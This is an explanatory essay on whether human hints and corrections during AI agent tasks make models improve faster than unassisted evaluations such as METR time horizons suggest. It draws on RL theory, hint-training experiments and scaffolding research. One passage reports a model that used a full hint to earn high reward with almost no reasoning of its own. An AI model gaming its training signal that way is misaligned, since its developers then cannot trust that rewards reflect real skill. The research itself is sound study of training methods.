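# Human guidance as training data: does occasional help make AI improve faster than autonomous tests suggest?

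## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by itself, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. People who use agents often give them hints or corrections, and the record of the finished job can later serve as training data for a new model. Researchers disagree about whether this occasional help makes AI improve faster than tests of unaided models suggest. The answer matters for forecasts, which rely on such tests, and for developers' safety policies, which base many precautions on what a model can do autonomously.

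Suppose a company asks a coding agent to rebuild the software that sends its invoices, a job that would take an engineer a day. Early on, the agent decides to identify customers by email address. The rest of its code depends on that choice, and at the end the tests fail because some customers share an address. An engineer reads the log and writes one sentence telling the agent to use account numbers instead. The agent reworks the code, the tests pass, and the company keeps the record for training.

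The case is invented, but the pattern is known. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that one wrong action by a coding agent can misdirect its later decisions and make recovery harder. They built a small monitoring model that checks each action before the agent takes it, then allows it, redirects it or pauses for a person. The model raised task completion by up to 14% on one set of software tasks and up to 10% on another.

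### Reach, learning and rate

The claim that human help speeds up AI progress has three links:

- **Reach**: help extends what an agent gets done.
- **Learning**: training on the helped attempts teaches the next model to succeed unaided.
- **Rate**: this makes progress faster than forecasters assume.

Guidance can extend an agent's reach without the agent learning from it. The engineer's sentence fixed the invoice job but may not improve any later work. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a study of how people follow and redirect coding agents, reports that current agents rarely learn from earlier interactions, so the next agent on a similar job may pick the email address again.

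Training on the record does not guarantee that the model can do the job alone either. In *Wink* (2026), a paper on coding agents that go astray, the record is a single sequence of the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The engineer's correction is one of those user messages, so a model trained on the unedited record practises doing the job after someone has pointed out the mistake. To do the job alone, it has to choose the account number without that help. The learning link depends on transfer, which is improvement on the unaided task that results from training on guided successes. Guided successes are rollouts (complete attempts) that succeeded with help.

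The claim about learning can be true even if the claim about rate is false. Suppose the new model does choose the account number. It might have learned to do so without corrections, through more unaided attempts or practice on easier jobs, and engineers have limited time to write corrections.

Testing the rate link also requires a definition of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used effective compute in its 2025 survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Effective compute measures how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms. If computing power doubles and new algorithms need half as much of it, the gain is fourfold. METR asked how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative gain as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20%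 among eight AI forecasting experts and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

AI progress has since accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. That could happen even if nobody trained a model on corrections, so faster progress is not by itself evidence for the claim. If people steer those research agents, however, their help contributes to the speed-up through reach alone, without any model learning from it.

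### How a model learns from its attempts

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. The model draws from those probabilities, so it attempts the same task differently each time. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses this variation to train the model in four steps.

1. Someone prepares a task: an instruction and an automatic checker. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a bug and a set of failing tests.
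2. The model attempts the task several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout.
3. The checker scores every rollout. In the simplest case it runs the tests and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that the behaviour in the successful rollouts becomes more likely.

One common method for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others on the same task. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass. The average score is 0.25, so the two passes are above average and the six failures below, and training adjusts the weights to make what the two passing rollouts did more likely. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every rollout scores exactly the average and the model learns nothing from the task. A short formula relates the strength of the learning signal to the pass rate, which is the share of rollouts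 that succeed. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At around 70%, one might drop the task and move on to harder ones.

The checker's score also gives little information because it reduces a whole rollout to one number, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoScaffold*. An agent that got the invoice job right except for the customer key receives the same zero as an agent that deleted the code.

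Supervised fine-tuning is the other way to change the weights. It makes the model more likely to reproduce an attempt that somebody has selected as good. This works with a single attempt, whereas reinforcement learning needs several with different scores. A company could therefore train the model directly on the corrected invoice record, even if no unaided rollout had ever passed.

### Near misses, scaffolds and where the ideas come from

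A model's autonomous limit is the hardest set of tasks it completes at a stated success rate with no human help after the instructions. Some tasks beyond this limit are hopeless for the model. Others, such as the invoice job, are near misses, which the model never or almost never completes alone but can complete with a little help.

A test without help cannot distinguish failures that a little help would fix from those it would not. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The figures don't show how many of the consistent failures would have been successes with one sentence of help.

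The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky raised the same difficulty about children. His zone of proximal development is the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with an adult's guidance or together with more able peers. Vygotsky gave examples of children who did equally well alone but had different zones, and he thought the assisted level more relevant to teaching, according to *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004). He also claimed that processes that at first operate only in cooperation with others become, once internalised, part of what the child achieves independently (passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*).

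David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" in 1976 in a study of a tutor helping young children build a wooden pyramid. They did not cite Vygotsky, as Stone (1998) notes in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, and other writers later connected scaffolding to his work. The tutor takes control of the parts of the task that are beyond the child, so that the child can concentrate on the rest. Wood, Bruner and Ross also required that the child come away understanding the task better and needing less help the next time. Pea treats this withdrawal of help, which later authors named "fading", as part of the definition. In his view, if the support is never withdrawn, the achievement belongs to the person and the tool together, and the support should not be called scaffolding.

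That criterion separates two things called scaffolds in AI. A training scaffold is a hint, strategy or partial solution that the model gets during training but not during testing. An agent harness, which many engineers, including METR's, also call a scaffold, is the software around a deployed model, including its tools, memory and prompts, and it stays in place. The difference matters for the learning link. If the company adds "identify customers by account number" to its agent's permanent instructions, the agent will do better on invoices, but the model's weights won't change.

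The evidence that scaffolding teaches children is weaker than its fame suggests. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues compared four ways of teaching the construction task to 32 three-year-olds, eight per group. The children whose tutor gave more help after a failure and less after a success did best when they later worked alone. Stone pointed out that nobody had measured what the children could do beforehand. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 children and found no advantage for this adjusted help. All four groups were taught, so the result counts against one rule for giving help but leaves open whether help is better than no help. An earlier study described by Stone comes closer to testing transfer, because it measured 29 children before and after the help on puzzles other than the one they had practised. Both groups improved,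 and the group with more closely adjusted help improved more. But the sample was small, and again every child had help.

Machine learning has its own tradition of preparing learners for hard tasks with easier ones. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) proposed showing a model easy examples first. If $P(z)$ is the mix of examples the model should finally master, training at stage $\lambda$ uses a mix proportional to $W_\lambda(z)P(z)$. The weights $W_\lambda$ favour easy examples at first. As $\lambda$ rises, no weight falls and the variety of examples grows, until every weight is 1 at the last stage. In one experiment, a network learned to sort images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It did best when it spent the first half of its training time only on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network that saw the easy and harder shapes mixed from the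 start did worse, as did one that saw only the easy shapes.

In curriculum learning, nobody helps the network during an attempt. The trainer only chooses which examples it sees and when. Curriculum learning is therefore an alternative to human correction as well as a precursor of it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described tasks with a pass rate of zero becoming learnable after some training on easier ones. When a task is nearly within reach like this, a person's help brings about sooner a success that would have come anyway, and the rate link depends on how much sooner.

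### What a person can tell the learner

"Human guidance" covers several things that differ a good deal in how much they convey. The invoice job shows the range.

| Form of guidance | In the invoice job | What the learner gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Someone picks this job because models nearly manage it | Practice at a useful difficulty, and nothing about the solution |
| Writing the checker | Someone adds a test with two customers at one address | A standard of success, in the form of pass or fail |
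| Hint | "Think about what identifies a customer" | Where to look; the learner still has to find the answer |
| Correction | "Use the account number instead" | Which step was wrong and what belongs in its place |
| Takeover | The engineer rewrites the customer records and hands the job back | A stretch of correct work that starts from the agent's own mistake |
| Full demonstration | The engineer does the whole job | Every step of a success, perhaps along a path the agent would never take |
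| Verdict on the result | The engineer reads the finished code and rejects it | One judgement on the whole, including qualities that the tests miss |

People already choose tasks and write checkers for ordinary reinforcement learning on a large scale. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. The claim, however, mainly concerns hints, corrections and takeovers. Any of these is an intervention if a person makes it while an agent is working.

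Zhang and colleagues warn that too strong a scaffold can let a model succeed without learning to solve the task on its own, so more information is not always better for the learner. The verdict has a different use in work that has no automatic checker. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff scored the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On a task like that, a person has to do the checking, and each score takes working time.

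### What a time horizon measures

Discussions of the rate of progress usually turn on METR's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

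where $t$ is the human time and $a$ and $b$ are fitted for each model. The 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which the curve crosses one half, so that $\log t = a/b$. METR's update of November 2026 put recent models, GPT-6 Astra among them, at tasks of about a human working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

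The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. It is also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon may therefore grow faster for a while because models are on an easy stretch of the scale, without any change in how they learn.

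The time horizon comes from an unassisted evaluation, a test in which the model gets no human help after the instructions. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR, says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets a manager's feedback or one who works entirely alone, since none of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a human. The author also cautions against converting horizons into saved labour, because an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and each intervention will then take more work.

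The engineer's sentence adds nothing to the time horizon of the model that needed it, but if training on the record works, the next model's horizon rises. The measured trend therefore already includes whatever earlier models learned from people's corrections. A forecaster who extends that trend assumes that such help will keep adding about as much to growth as it has so far. The rate link holds only if help starts to add more than that, or if the forecaster uses a model of progress that leaves help out.

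## Theory: why tasks a model almost solves are worth training on

Human help can add to the trend only if a model learns from the attempts that succeed with that help. Reinforcement learning theory gives a reason to expect this for tasks the model almost solves. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, but a little help can produce some successes to learn from. However, training may improve every step except the one the person supplied, so the theory only partly supports the claim that models learn from helped attempts.

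### When a group of rollouts teaches something

GRPO's comparison between rollouts on the same task takes the form of an advantage. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$, with a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0, it is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The program makes the words of rollout $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of $A_i$ determines how strongly it does so.

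For rewards of 0 and 1, $s = \sqrt{\bar{R}(1-\bar{R})}$. Leaving out $\epsilon$, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\bar{R})/\bar{R}}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{\bar{R}/(1-\bar{R})}$. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the successes get +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If one of sixteen succeeds, it gets +3.87 and the failures −0.26, so a lone success is weighted heavily. The advantages in a group always add to zero. When all rollouts fail or all succeed, each $R_i$ equals $\bar{R}$ and every advantage is zero.

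Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a gate. The average squared advantage in a mixed group is close to 1 however many rollouts passed, so the main thing is whether the group is mixed at all. Suppose each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the pass rate. All $G$ fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$, so the chance of a mixed group is

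$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

For small $p$ this is roughly $Gp$. Doubling the number of rollouts then about doubles the chance of learning something.

| Pass rate | Mixed groups, $G=8$ | Mixed groups, $G=16$ | Mixed groups, $G=64$ | Variance $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3% | 6% | 22% | 0.004 |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | 0.09 |
| 39% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.24 |
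| 70% | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 0.21 |
| 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% | 0.02 |

The last column matters for versions of GRPO that don't divide by $s$. Zhang and colleagues note that in these versions the size of an update also depends on how much the rewards vary within the group. The expected variance is $\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)$, which peaks at a pass rate of one half.

The chance of a mixed group is also highest at a pass rate of one half, and Liao and colleagues conclude that the best hint is one that brings the pass rate there. The best hint therefore changes as the model improves. In large groups, though, the peak is very flat. With 16 rollouts, any pass rate between 20% and 80% gives a mixed group at least 97% of the time, so a trainer who divides by $s$ doesn't need to choose the hint very carefully, as long as it moves the pass rate well away from zero.

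### One hard step among ten

Suppose the invoice job has ten steps. The agent gets nine of them right 90% of the time each. The remaining one is deciding what identifies a customer, and the agent gets that right 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, the pass rate is

$$0.9^9 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0039$$

or about 0.4%. Around 6% of groups of 16 are then mixed, and the trainer runs some 17 groups, more than 260 rollouts, for each one that teaches anything.

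Now the trainer adds a sentence to the task, telling the model to use account numbers to identify customers. The model then gets the hard step right, so the pass rate rises to $0.9^9$, or about 39%, and all but one in 2,500 groups are mixed. The share of groups with a learning signal is about 17 times what it was without the added sentence.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps probably overestimates how often the unaided agent completes the whole task. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with three billion weights on chains of school mathematics problems, in which each question uses the answer to the one before. The model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would solve 69% of chains of two and 57% of chains of three, but it solved only 35% and 20%. Keeping track of intermediate results is a separate skill, and a model that lacks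 it will fail long tasks more often than its accuracy on the individual steps suggests. Without a hint, groups of attempts that include both successes and failures would then be even rarer.

### What the hint leaves untaught

With the hint, all sixteen rollouts use the account number, so whether they pass depends on the other nine steps. The successful rollouts push the model towards using the account number and the failed ones push it away. Since the advantages add up to zero, these effects roughly cancel, and the reward now trains the nine easy steps.

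Suppose training makes those nine steps perfect. The pass rate rises from 39% to 100% with the hint, but only from 0.4% to 1% without it, because the agent still nearly always picks the email address. That small gain has some value, since about 15% of unaided groups of 16 would then be mixed, up from 6%. A rare unaided success would have taught the missing step directly. The one rollout that passed chose the account number and almost all of the other fifteen did not, so the difference in reward would reinforce that choice. The hint provides much more learning signal, but that signal trains the steps the agent already usually gets right.

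Zhang and colleagues analyze only the signal the model gets while it can see the hint, and they leave the effect on the task without the hint to future work. The hint is part of the prompt, so training never makes the model more likely to write it. Following their formula alone would mean giving a helpful hint on every attempt. Instead, they use general strategies in at most half of the groups, and in their test, constant hints left the model slightly worse than training with no hints. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model given the full hint quickly earned high rewards by using it to answer in a few words, with almost no reasoning of its own.

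Skills learned with the hint could still transfer by themselves to tasks without it, because the same weights produce the agent's behaviour in both cases. An agent that has practised building hundreds of invoice systems on account numbers may come to choose account numbers unprompted. The formula allows for this but doesn't predict how often it will happen.

A weaker hint lets the agent learn the hard step from the reward. Suppose the hint "think about what identifies a customer" raises the agent's success on that step from 1% to 25%. The pass rate is then about 10%, and 80% of groups of 16 rollouts contain both passes and failures. That is fewer than with the stronger hint, but the rollouts now differ on the hard step, and those that get it right are more likely to be rewarded. As the agent improves, the trainer can make the hint vaguer and finally drop it.

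Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same line with an example from algebra. "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a strategy that the model might have found alone, whereas writing out the factors does the critical step for it. They define a measure called hint reliance. For a successful attempt $\tau$ at a question $q$ with hint $h$, it is

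$$\rho = \log \pi(\tau \mid q + h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model produces the attempt. A value near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write the same solution without the hint. If $p_h$ is the pass rate with the hint and $\rho_c$ the average reliance of the successful attempts, they prove that the unaided pass rate satisfies

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

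In the invoice example, the strong hint makes a successful attempt 100 times as likely, so $\rho_c = \log 100 \approx 4.6$. The bound gives $p \ge 0.39/100$, which is exactly the agent's initial pass rate. The inequality compares one model with and without the hint at a single moment, so it cannot by itself show that training will transfer. It becomes useful when tracked over time, because if training raises $p_h$ and keeps reliance low, the unaided pass rate has to rise as well.

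The inequality also means that the lower a hint's reliance, the less it can raise the pass rate. A hint that raises the pass rate a hundredfold must have a reliance of at least $\log 100$, however it is worded.

Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints, rewarding it for producing mixed groups, in which some attempts succeed and others fail, and penalising reliance on the hints. On one geometry problem, it wrote an 18-word strategy that gave a pass rate of 13%. A version trained without the penalty wrote a 108-word hint that set up the equations, and the pass rate was 38%. With groups of eight attempts, the size they used, about 67% of groups would be mixed at the first rate and 98% at the second. The vaguer hint would therefore leave about a third of groups unmixed, but the learner would have to do the mathematics itself.

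Related theory on withdrawing help gradually comes from a different problem. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) studied agents that must eventually work within a strict budget, for example of words or energy. Their trainer starts with a loose budget and always picks the tightest one under which the agent still succeeds often enough. They prove that in a simple branching environment this speeds up learning compared with imposing the final budget from the start. Training with hints involves the same difficulty, because the agent almost never earns a reward under the final conditions, whether those are a strict budget or no hints.

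Another approach changes the update instead of the hint. In *Beacon* (2026), the model makes its attempt with the hint in view, but the training program computes the update as if the hint had not been there. This acts directly on the chance that the agent chooses the account number without the hint. Successes and failures also largely stop cancelling out, because GRPO limits how far a single update can go. By the formula in *Beacon*, if a choice is far less likely without the hint than with it, this limit removes the push from failures and keeps the push from successes. The remaining push is weak at first, only a hundredth of its normal size in the invoice example. Liao and colleagues advise against removing the hint in this way because the attempts then come from a different situation than the one the program is updating, which they report makes training markedly less stable.

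The model could also learn to produce the hint itself. If the agent starts the job by asking itself what identifies a customer and writing down an answer, that answer is part of the rollout, so the reward can strengthen it. But the agent still has to write the right answer occasionally, so rare successes remain a problem. A person's correction could also help through supervised fine-tuning on a record edited so that the correct choice appears as the agent's own. This directly raises the probability of the hard step, but the model may memorise the choice for this job without learning when it applies.

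In Liao and colleagues' method, the model writes its own hints from a reference solution that it won't have at test time. Someone has to obtain that solution but doesn't have to watch the model's attempt. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) gives a reason for caution about all these remedies. In a small experiment, supplying the missing set-up of physics problems in five different ways brought no demonstrated gain on new problems over ordinary reinforcement learning.

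### Short tasks first

When a person does part of a long task, the model is left with a shorter one. Motwani and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, training on shorter tasks first cuts the number of rollouts needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the task.

They model a task as a sequence of $H$ steps. Step $j$ succeeds with probability $q_j$ if all the earlier steps were right, and the checker rewards an attempt only if every step is right. The pass rate is therefore the product $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_H$. They measure how useful a batch of $N$ rollouts is by the signal-to-noise ratio of the resulting update. A ratio of 1 guarantees half as much improvement as a noise-free update would, and the ratio grows in proportion to $N$ times the pass rate. A trainer who wants steady progress therefore needs more rollouts as successes become rarer.

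Suppose a task has twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Its pass rate is about one in a million, so if it trains on the full task from the start, a useful update takes on the order of a million rollouts. That number grows exponentially with the length of the task, doubling with each extra step.

The curriculum instead trains on the first step until the model has mastered it, then on the first two, and so on. For a final pass rate of $c$, each step has to reach a reliability of $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \approx -\ln(c)/H$. For twenty steps and a final pass rate of 50%, that is 96.6% per step. When training reaches the twentieth step, the first nineteen succeed together 52% of the time. If the model gets the new step right 50% of the time, it passes the whole task about 26% of the time, so successes are common from the beginning. The number of rollouts per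 update still has to grow with length, because failures are rare close to mastery and the batch must contain some, but it grows only in proportion to $H$. With $H$ stages, the total number of rollouts remains polynomial in $H$.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each position in the chain has its own weights, apart from one block that all share, so practice on short tasks cannot teach the skills peculiar to longer ones.
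- The trainer moves on only once the model has mastered a step, and the model does not forget earlier steps.
- At the start, no step is close to impossible or close to certain.
- Near mastery, the effect of the weights on success does not fade too quickly.

A real language model uses the same weights for everything, and the experiments in *h1* suggest that this matters. In theory, training on a random mix of all lengths should take only about $H$ times as long as following the curriculum. But with chains of up to five problems and equal computing power, the random mix lowered the model's accuracy on chains of two from 35% before training to 13%, while the curriculum raised it to 59%. The theory allows the random mix to slow learning but not to reduce accuracy, so something outside the theory, perhaps interference between lengths, must account for part of the curriculum's advantage.

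The theorem is also less relevant to near misses than its headline implies. It addresses tasks that are difficult because many fairly reliable steps must all succeed. The invoice job is difficult mainly because one step succeeds only 1% of the time. A curriculum can perfect the other nine steps first, which raises the pass rate to 1% and the share of mixed groups of 16 to 15%, but it can't help beyond that. A hint would be most useful on the remaining step.

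Motwani and colleagues find the same polynomial scaling if the trainer uses full-length tasks but rewards every correct step. A person who reads an attempt and marks where it first went wrong gives this kind of feedback. In the model, then, step-by-step human marking and a curriculum solve the same problem, but the curriculum doesn't need anyone to read the attempts. The exponential saving is also measured against training only on the longest tasks, which is a poor way to train. Developers who arrange tasks by difficulty already get much of that saving, so human help can speed them up only by what it adds beyond the curriculum.

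### The pass rates that developers want

The minimum pass rates that Barber and Denain heard from developers and their suppliers fit the theory well. One success in 64 or 128 rollouts means $Gp = 1$ if the group has that many rollouts, and about 63% of groups are then mixed. One success in 128 is 0.8%, well below the alternative rule of 2–3%, so a developer who can run larger groups can presumably use harder tasks. The unaided invoice job falls below all of these thresholds but would qualify with either hint.

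Interviewees also distrusted a pass rate of zero because the task may be impossible, for instance if its checker is faulty. One founder would want a second person to solve such a task blind before trusting it. A guided success removes much of the same doubt, because if the agent passes after the engineer's one sentence of guidance, the company learns that the task is feasible and that its agent was close to solving it.

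The formula does not explain the upper threshold of around 70%, since 99.7% of groups of 16 are still mixed there. Because $u(p)$ is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, a developer who sets the lower threshold at 2–3% should, by this formula, keep a task until the model solves it 97–98% of the time. The likely explanation is that the formula measures how often a task gives a signal but not how useful the signal is. At 70%, the model can gain at most 30 more percentage points on that task, and it may learn more from a rollout on a harder one.

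The interviewee who described tasks at a 0% pass rate becoming learnable suggested mixing them with others at 5% and 30%. The invoice example shows how such a task can become learnable without any help on the task itself. Suppose the agent practises other database work that also requires choosing a reliable key, and its success rate on that step rises from 1% to 10%. Its pass rate on the invoice job then rises to 3.9%, inside the range that developers want. This works only if the tasks share skills, and another interviewee asked for tasks that do.

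A model's true pass rate is also often above zero when its measured rate is zero. At a true pass rate of 2%, eight rollouts will all fail 85% of the time. Yang examined 121 cases in which a trained model solved a physics problem that its untrained version had failed in all eight attempts. Given 56 more attempts at each problem, the untrained version succeeded in 87 of the cases. In cases like these, a company that sent in an engineer after eight failures would have paid for a success that more rollouts would have produced.

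Other tasks stay out of reach for longer. Liao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 64,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem at each step, and collected 4,500 that the model had never solved. Training on those problems without hints barely improved the model, even with 32 rollouts per problem, because it had so few successes to learn from. Practice on easier problems had not brought them within reach either, so a hint may give the model a success that it would not otherwise have had for a long time.

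## Training experiments with hints for language models

Theory doesn't settle whether a model that succeeds with a hint also gets better at the task without one. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this with similar experiments. They train one copy of a model by ordinary reinforcement learning and another with hints on tasks it fails, then test both without hints. If the second copy scores higher, training with hints improved its unaided performance more than ordinary training would have.

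In these experiments, no person helped a model during training. The researchers used cheaper substitutes: solutions that people had already written, hints from a stronger model, or hints that the model wrote itself after seeing the answer. Most of the tasks are mathematics problems with a known answer. The models being trained, usually called students, have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, which is small for 2026. The experiments can show whether models learn from hints, but they are weaker evidence about people correcting large agents on long tasks.

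### Hints only after independent learning stalls

In *Scaf-GRPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) withheld help until the student model had stopped improving by itself. Their main student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which they trained on problems from DeepScaleR, a public collection. They discarded problems that were too easy for the student and half of those it could sometimes solve. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each known solution into three kinds of hint: the concept or formula needed, a plan, and a concrete calculation step.

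1. For the first 15% of training, the student gets no hints. Many early failures disappear in this period, for instance because the student learns the required answer format.
2. After that, whenever every rollout on a problem fails, the program adds the concept hint piece by piece and lets the student try again.
3. If the student still fails, the program goes on to the plan and then to the calculation step. It stops at the first success.
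4. The guided success replaces one of the failures in the group, and GRPO updates the weights as usual.

In a group of eight attempts, the one guided success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven unaided failures gets −0.38. The update makes the success more likely when the hint is present and the failures less likely when it is absent, so only the change to the failures acts directly on the unaided task. In the invoice job, the agent would become more likely to use account numbers when it has just read the hint, and less likely to use email addresses when it hasn't.

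Tested without hints, the main student averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 45.2% after plain GRPO. Four other students gained between 2.7 and 3.9 points. The most quoted result, a 44% relative improvement on the 2024 AIME competition, represents only four more problems solved, 13 out of 30 instead of 9, with one attempt at each.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also counted the problems that a student first solved only with a hint and later solved alone. Their smallest mathematics model had 2,670 such problems in the first 300 training steps, compared with 1,123 that went from failure to success under plain GRPO. For the main student, the counts were much closer, at 483 with hints and 434 under plain GRPO. Training with hints does seem to lead to independent successes, but a stronger student finds many of these without hints.

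The timing of hints matters a good deal. When hints were available from the start, the main student's score fell by 9%, to only about a point above plain GRPO. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found the same with a method called NuRL in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*. On one mathematics benchmark, a small Llama model scored 56.9% after plain GRPO. It scored 58.0% when it received hints only after GRPO had stopped improving it, and only on problems where every rollout failed. With hints on every problem from the beginning, it scored 53.4%.

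Liao and colleagues failed to replicate Scaf-GRPO's gains. They reran the method on 15,000 problems with three students and hints from GPT-5.2, and its average score was slightly below plain GRPO's for all three. One student, a Llama model that Zhang, Wu and colleagues had also used, gained 2.7 points in the original experiment but lost 0.4 in the rerun. Liao and colleagues were testing a rival method and didn't filter the problems by difficulty. Filtering doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because the original experiments showed a gain on unfiltered problems too. The method's benefit probably depends on details of the data and set-up that nobody has identified.

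### The opening of a human solution

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used solutions that people had written, though not to help a model. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The procedure has four steps.

1. Cut the written solution at evenly spaced points, which gives openings of increasing length.
2. Let the student try to finish from each opening, and keep the shortest one that leads to at least one success. If none does, keep a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
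3. Add the opening to the problem, with an instruction to study it and complete the solution.
4. Train on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems. The reward applies only to what the student writes, so it never practises producing the human text.

They compared this with plain reinforcement learning, with and without a thousand easier problems added. All scores below are percentages for single attempts without help. AIME and HMMT are competitions whose problems were not used in training, and HMMT is harder.

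| Training | The hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems, with openings | 15.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easier problems | 2.2 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard and 1,000 easier problems, with openings | 14.0 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

When the model trained only on the hard problems, the openings added just two points, because plain training had already raised the score from almost nothing to 13.6%. Ordinary training can evidently teach a model to solve some problems it has failed 128 times. When the training also included easier problems, the openings added nearly twelve points. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which the updates favour problems that already earn rewards and progress on the others stalls. Practice on easier tasks is the main alternative to human help, so this result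 supports using help.

Hints helped less consistently on the competition tests. Training on the easier problems without hints raised the AIME score by twelve points, and adding the openings as hints then made almost no difference. On the harder HMMT, both the easier problems and the hints improved the score. In this experiment, hints helped a lot on the hardest tasks, but training without them did more for general improvement.

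The method works even though the student never learns to write the opening and has to start without it in the test. Qu and colleagues explain this by noting that reasoning models given a partial solution often restate its steps, check them and go back to an earlier point. The student therefore also practises from positions it could have reached alone, and in the test it only has to get near one of them.

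The researchers tested this explanation by telling another copy of the student to continue from the opening without repeating or rephrasing any of it. This copy solved more problems than the first when it could see the opening, but fewer when it couldn't. By the same logic, an agent told to use account numbers would learn more if it first worked out for itself why email addresses fail.

### Correcting the first mistake

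In the invoice job, the engineer corrected a particular mistake after the agent had made it, rather than giving a hint at the start of the task. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a method closer to the engineer's. The student model, again Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compared its own failed attempt with a reference solution, found the first wrong step and wrote a single step to replace it.

The experiment tested this on 334 problems that the student had failed 128 times, with 32 new continuations for each. Continuing from the original mistake solved 29 problems, starting again from scratch solved 40, and continuing from the corrected step solved 80. The results depended on the quality of the correction: those the student wrote without a reference solution led to success on 47 problems, while those a larger model wrote with the solution led to success on 101. Even so, fixing the first mistake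 left more than two thirds of the problems unsolved, so most were not near misses that one correction could fix.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the student on its own attempt up to the mistake, followed by the corrected step, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. They left out the rest of the successful attempt. Including it nearly halved the number of problems the fine-tuned student could solve, and they suspect it narrows what the student later explores. The final model scored almost 14 points higher than the original, untrained model on 40 olympiad-level problems from IMO-AnswerBench, but this gain includes whatever reinforcement learning alone would have achieved.

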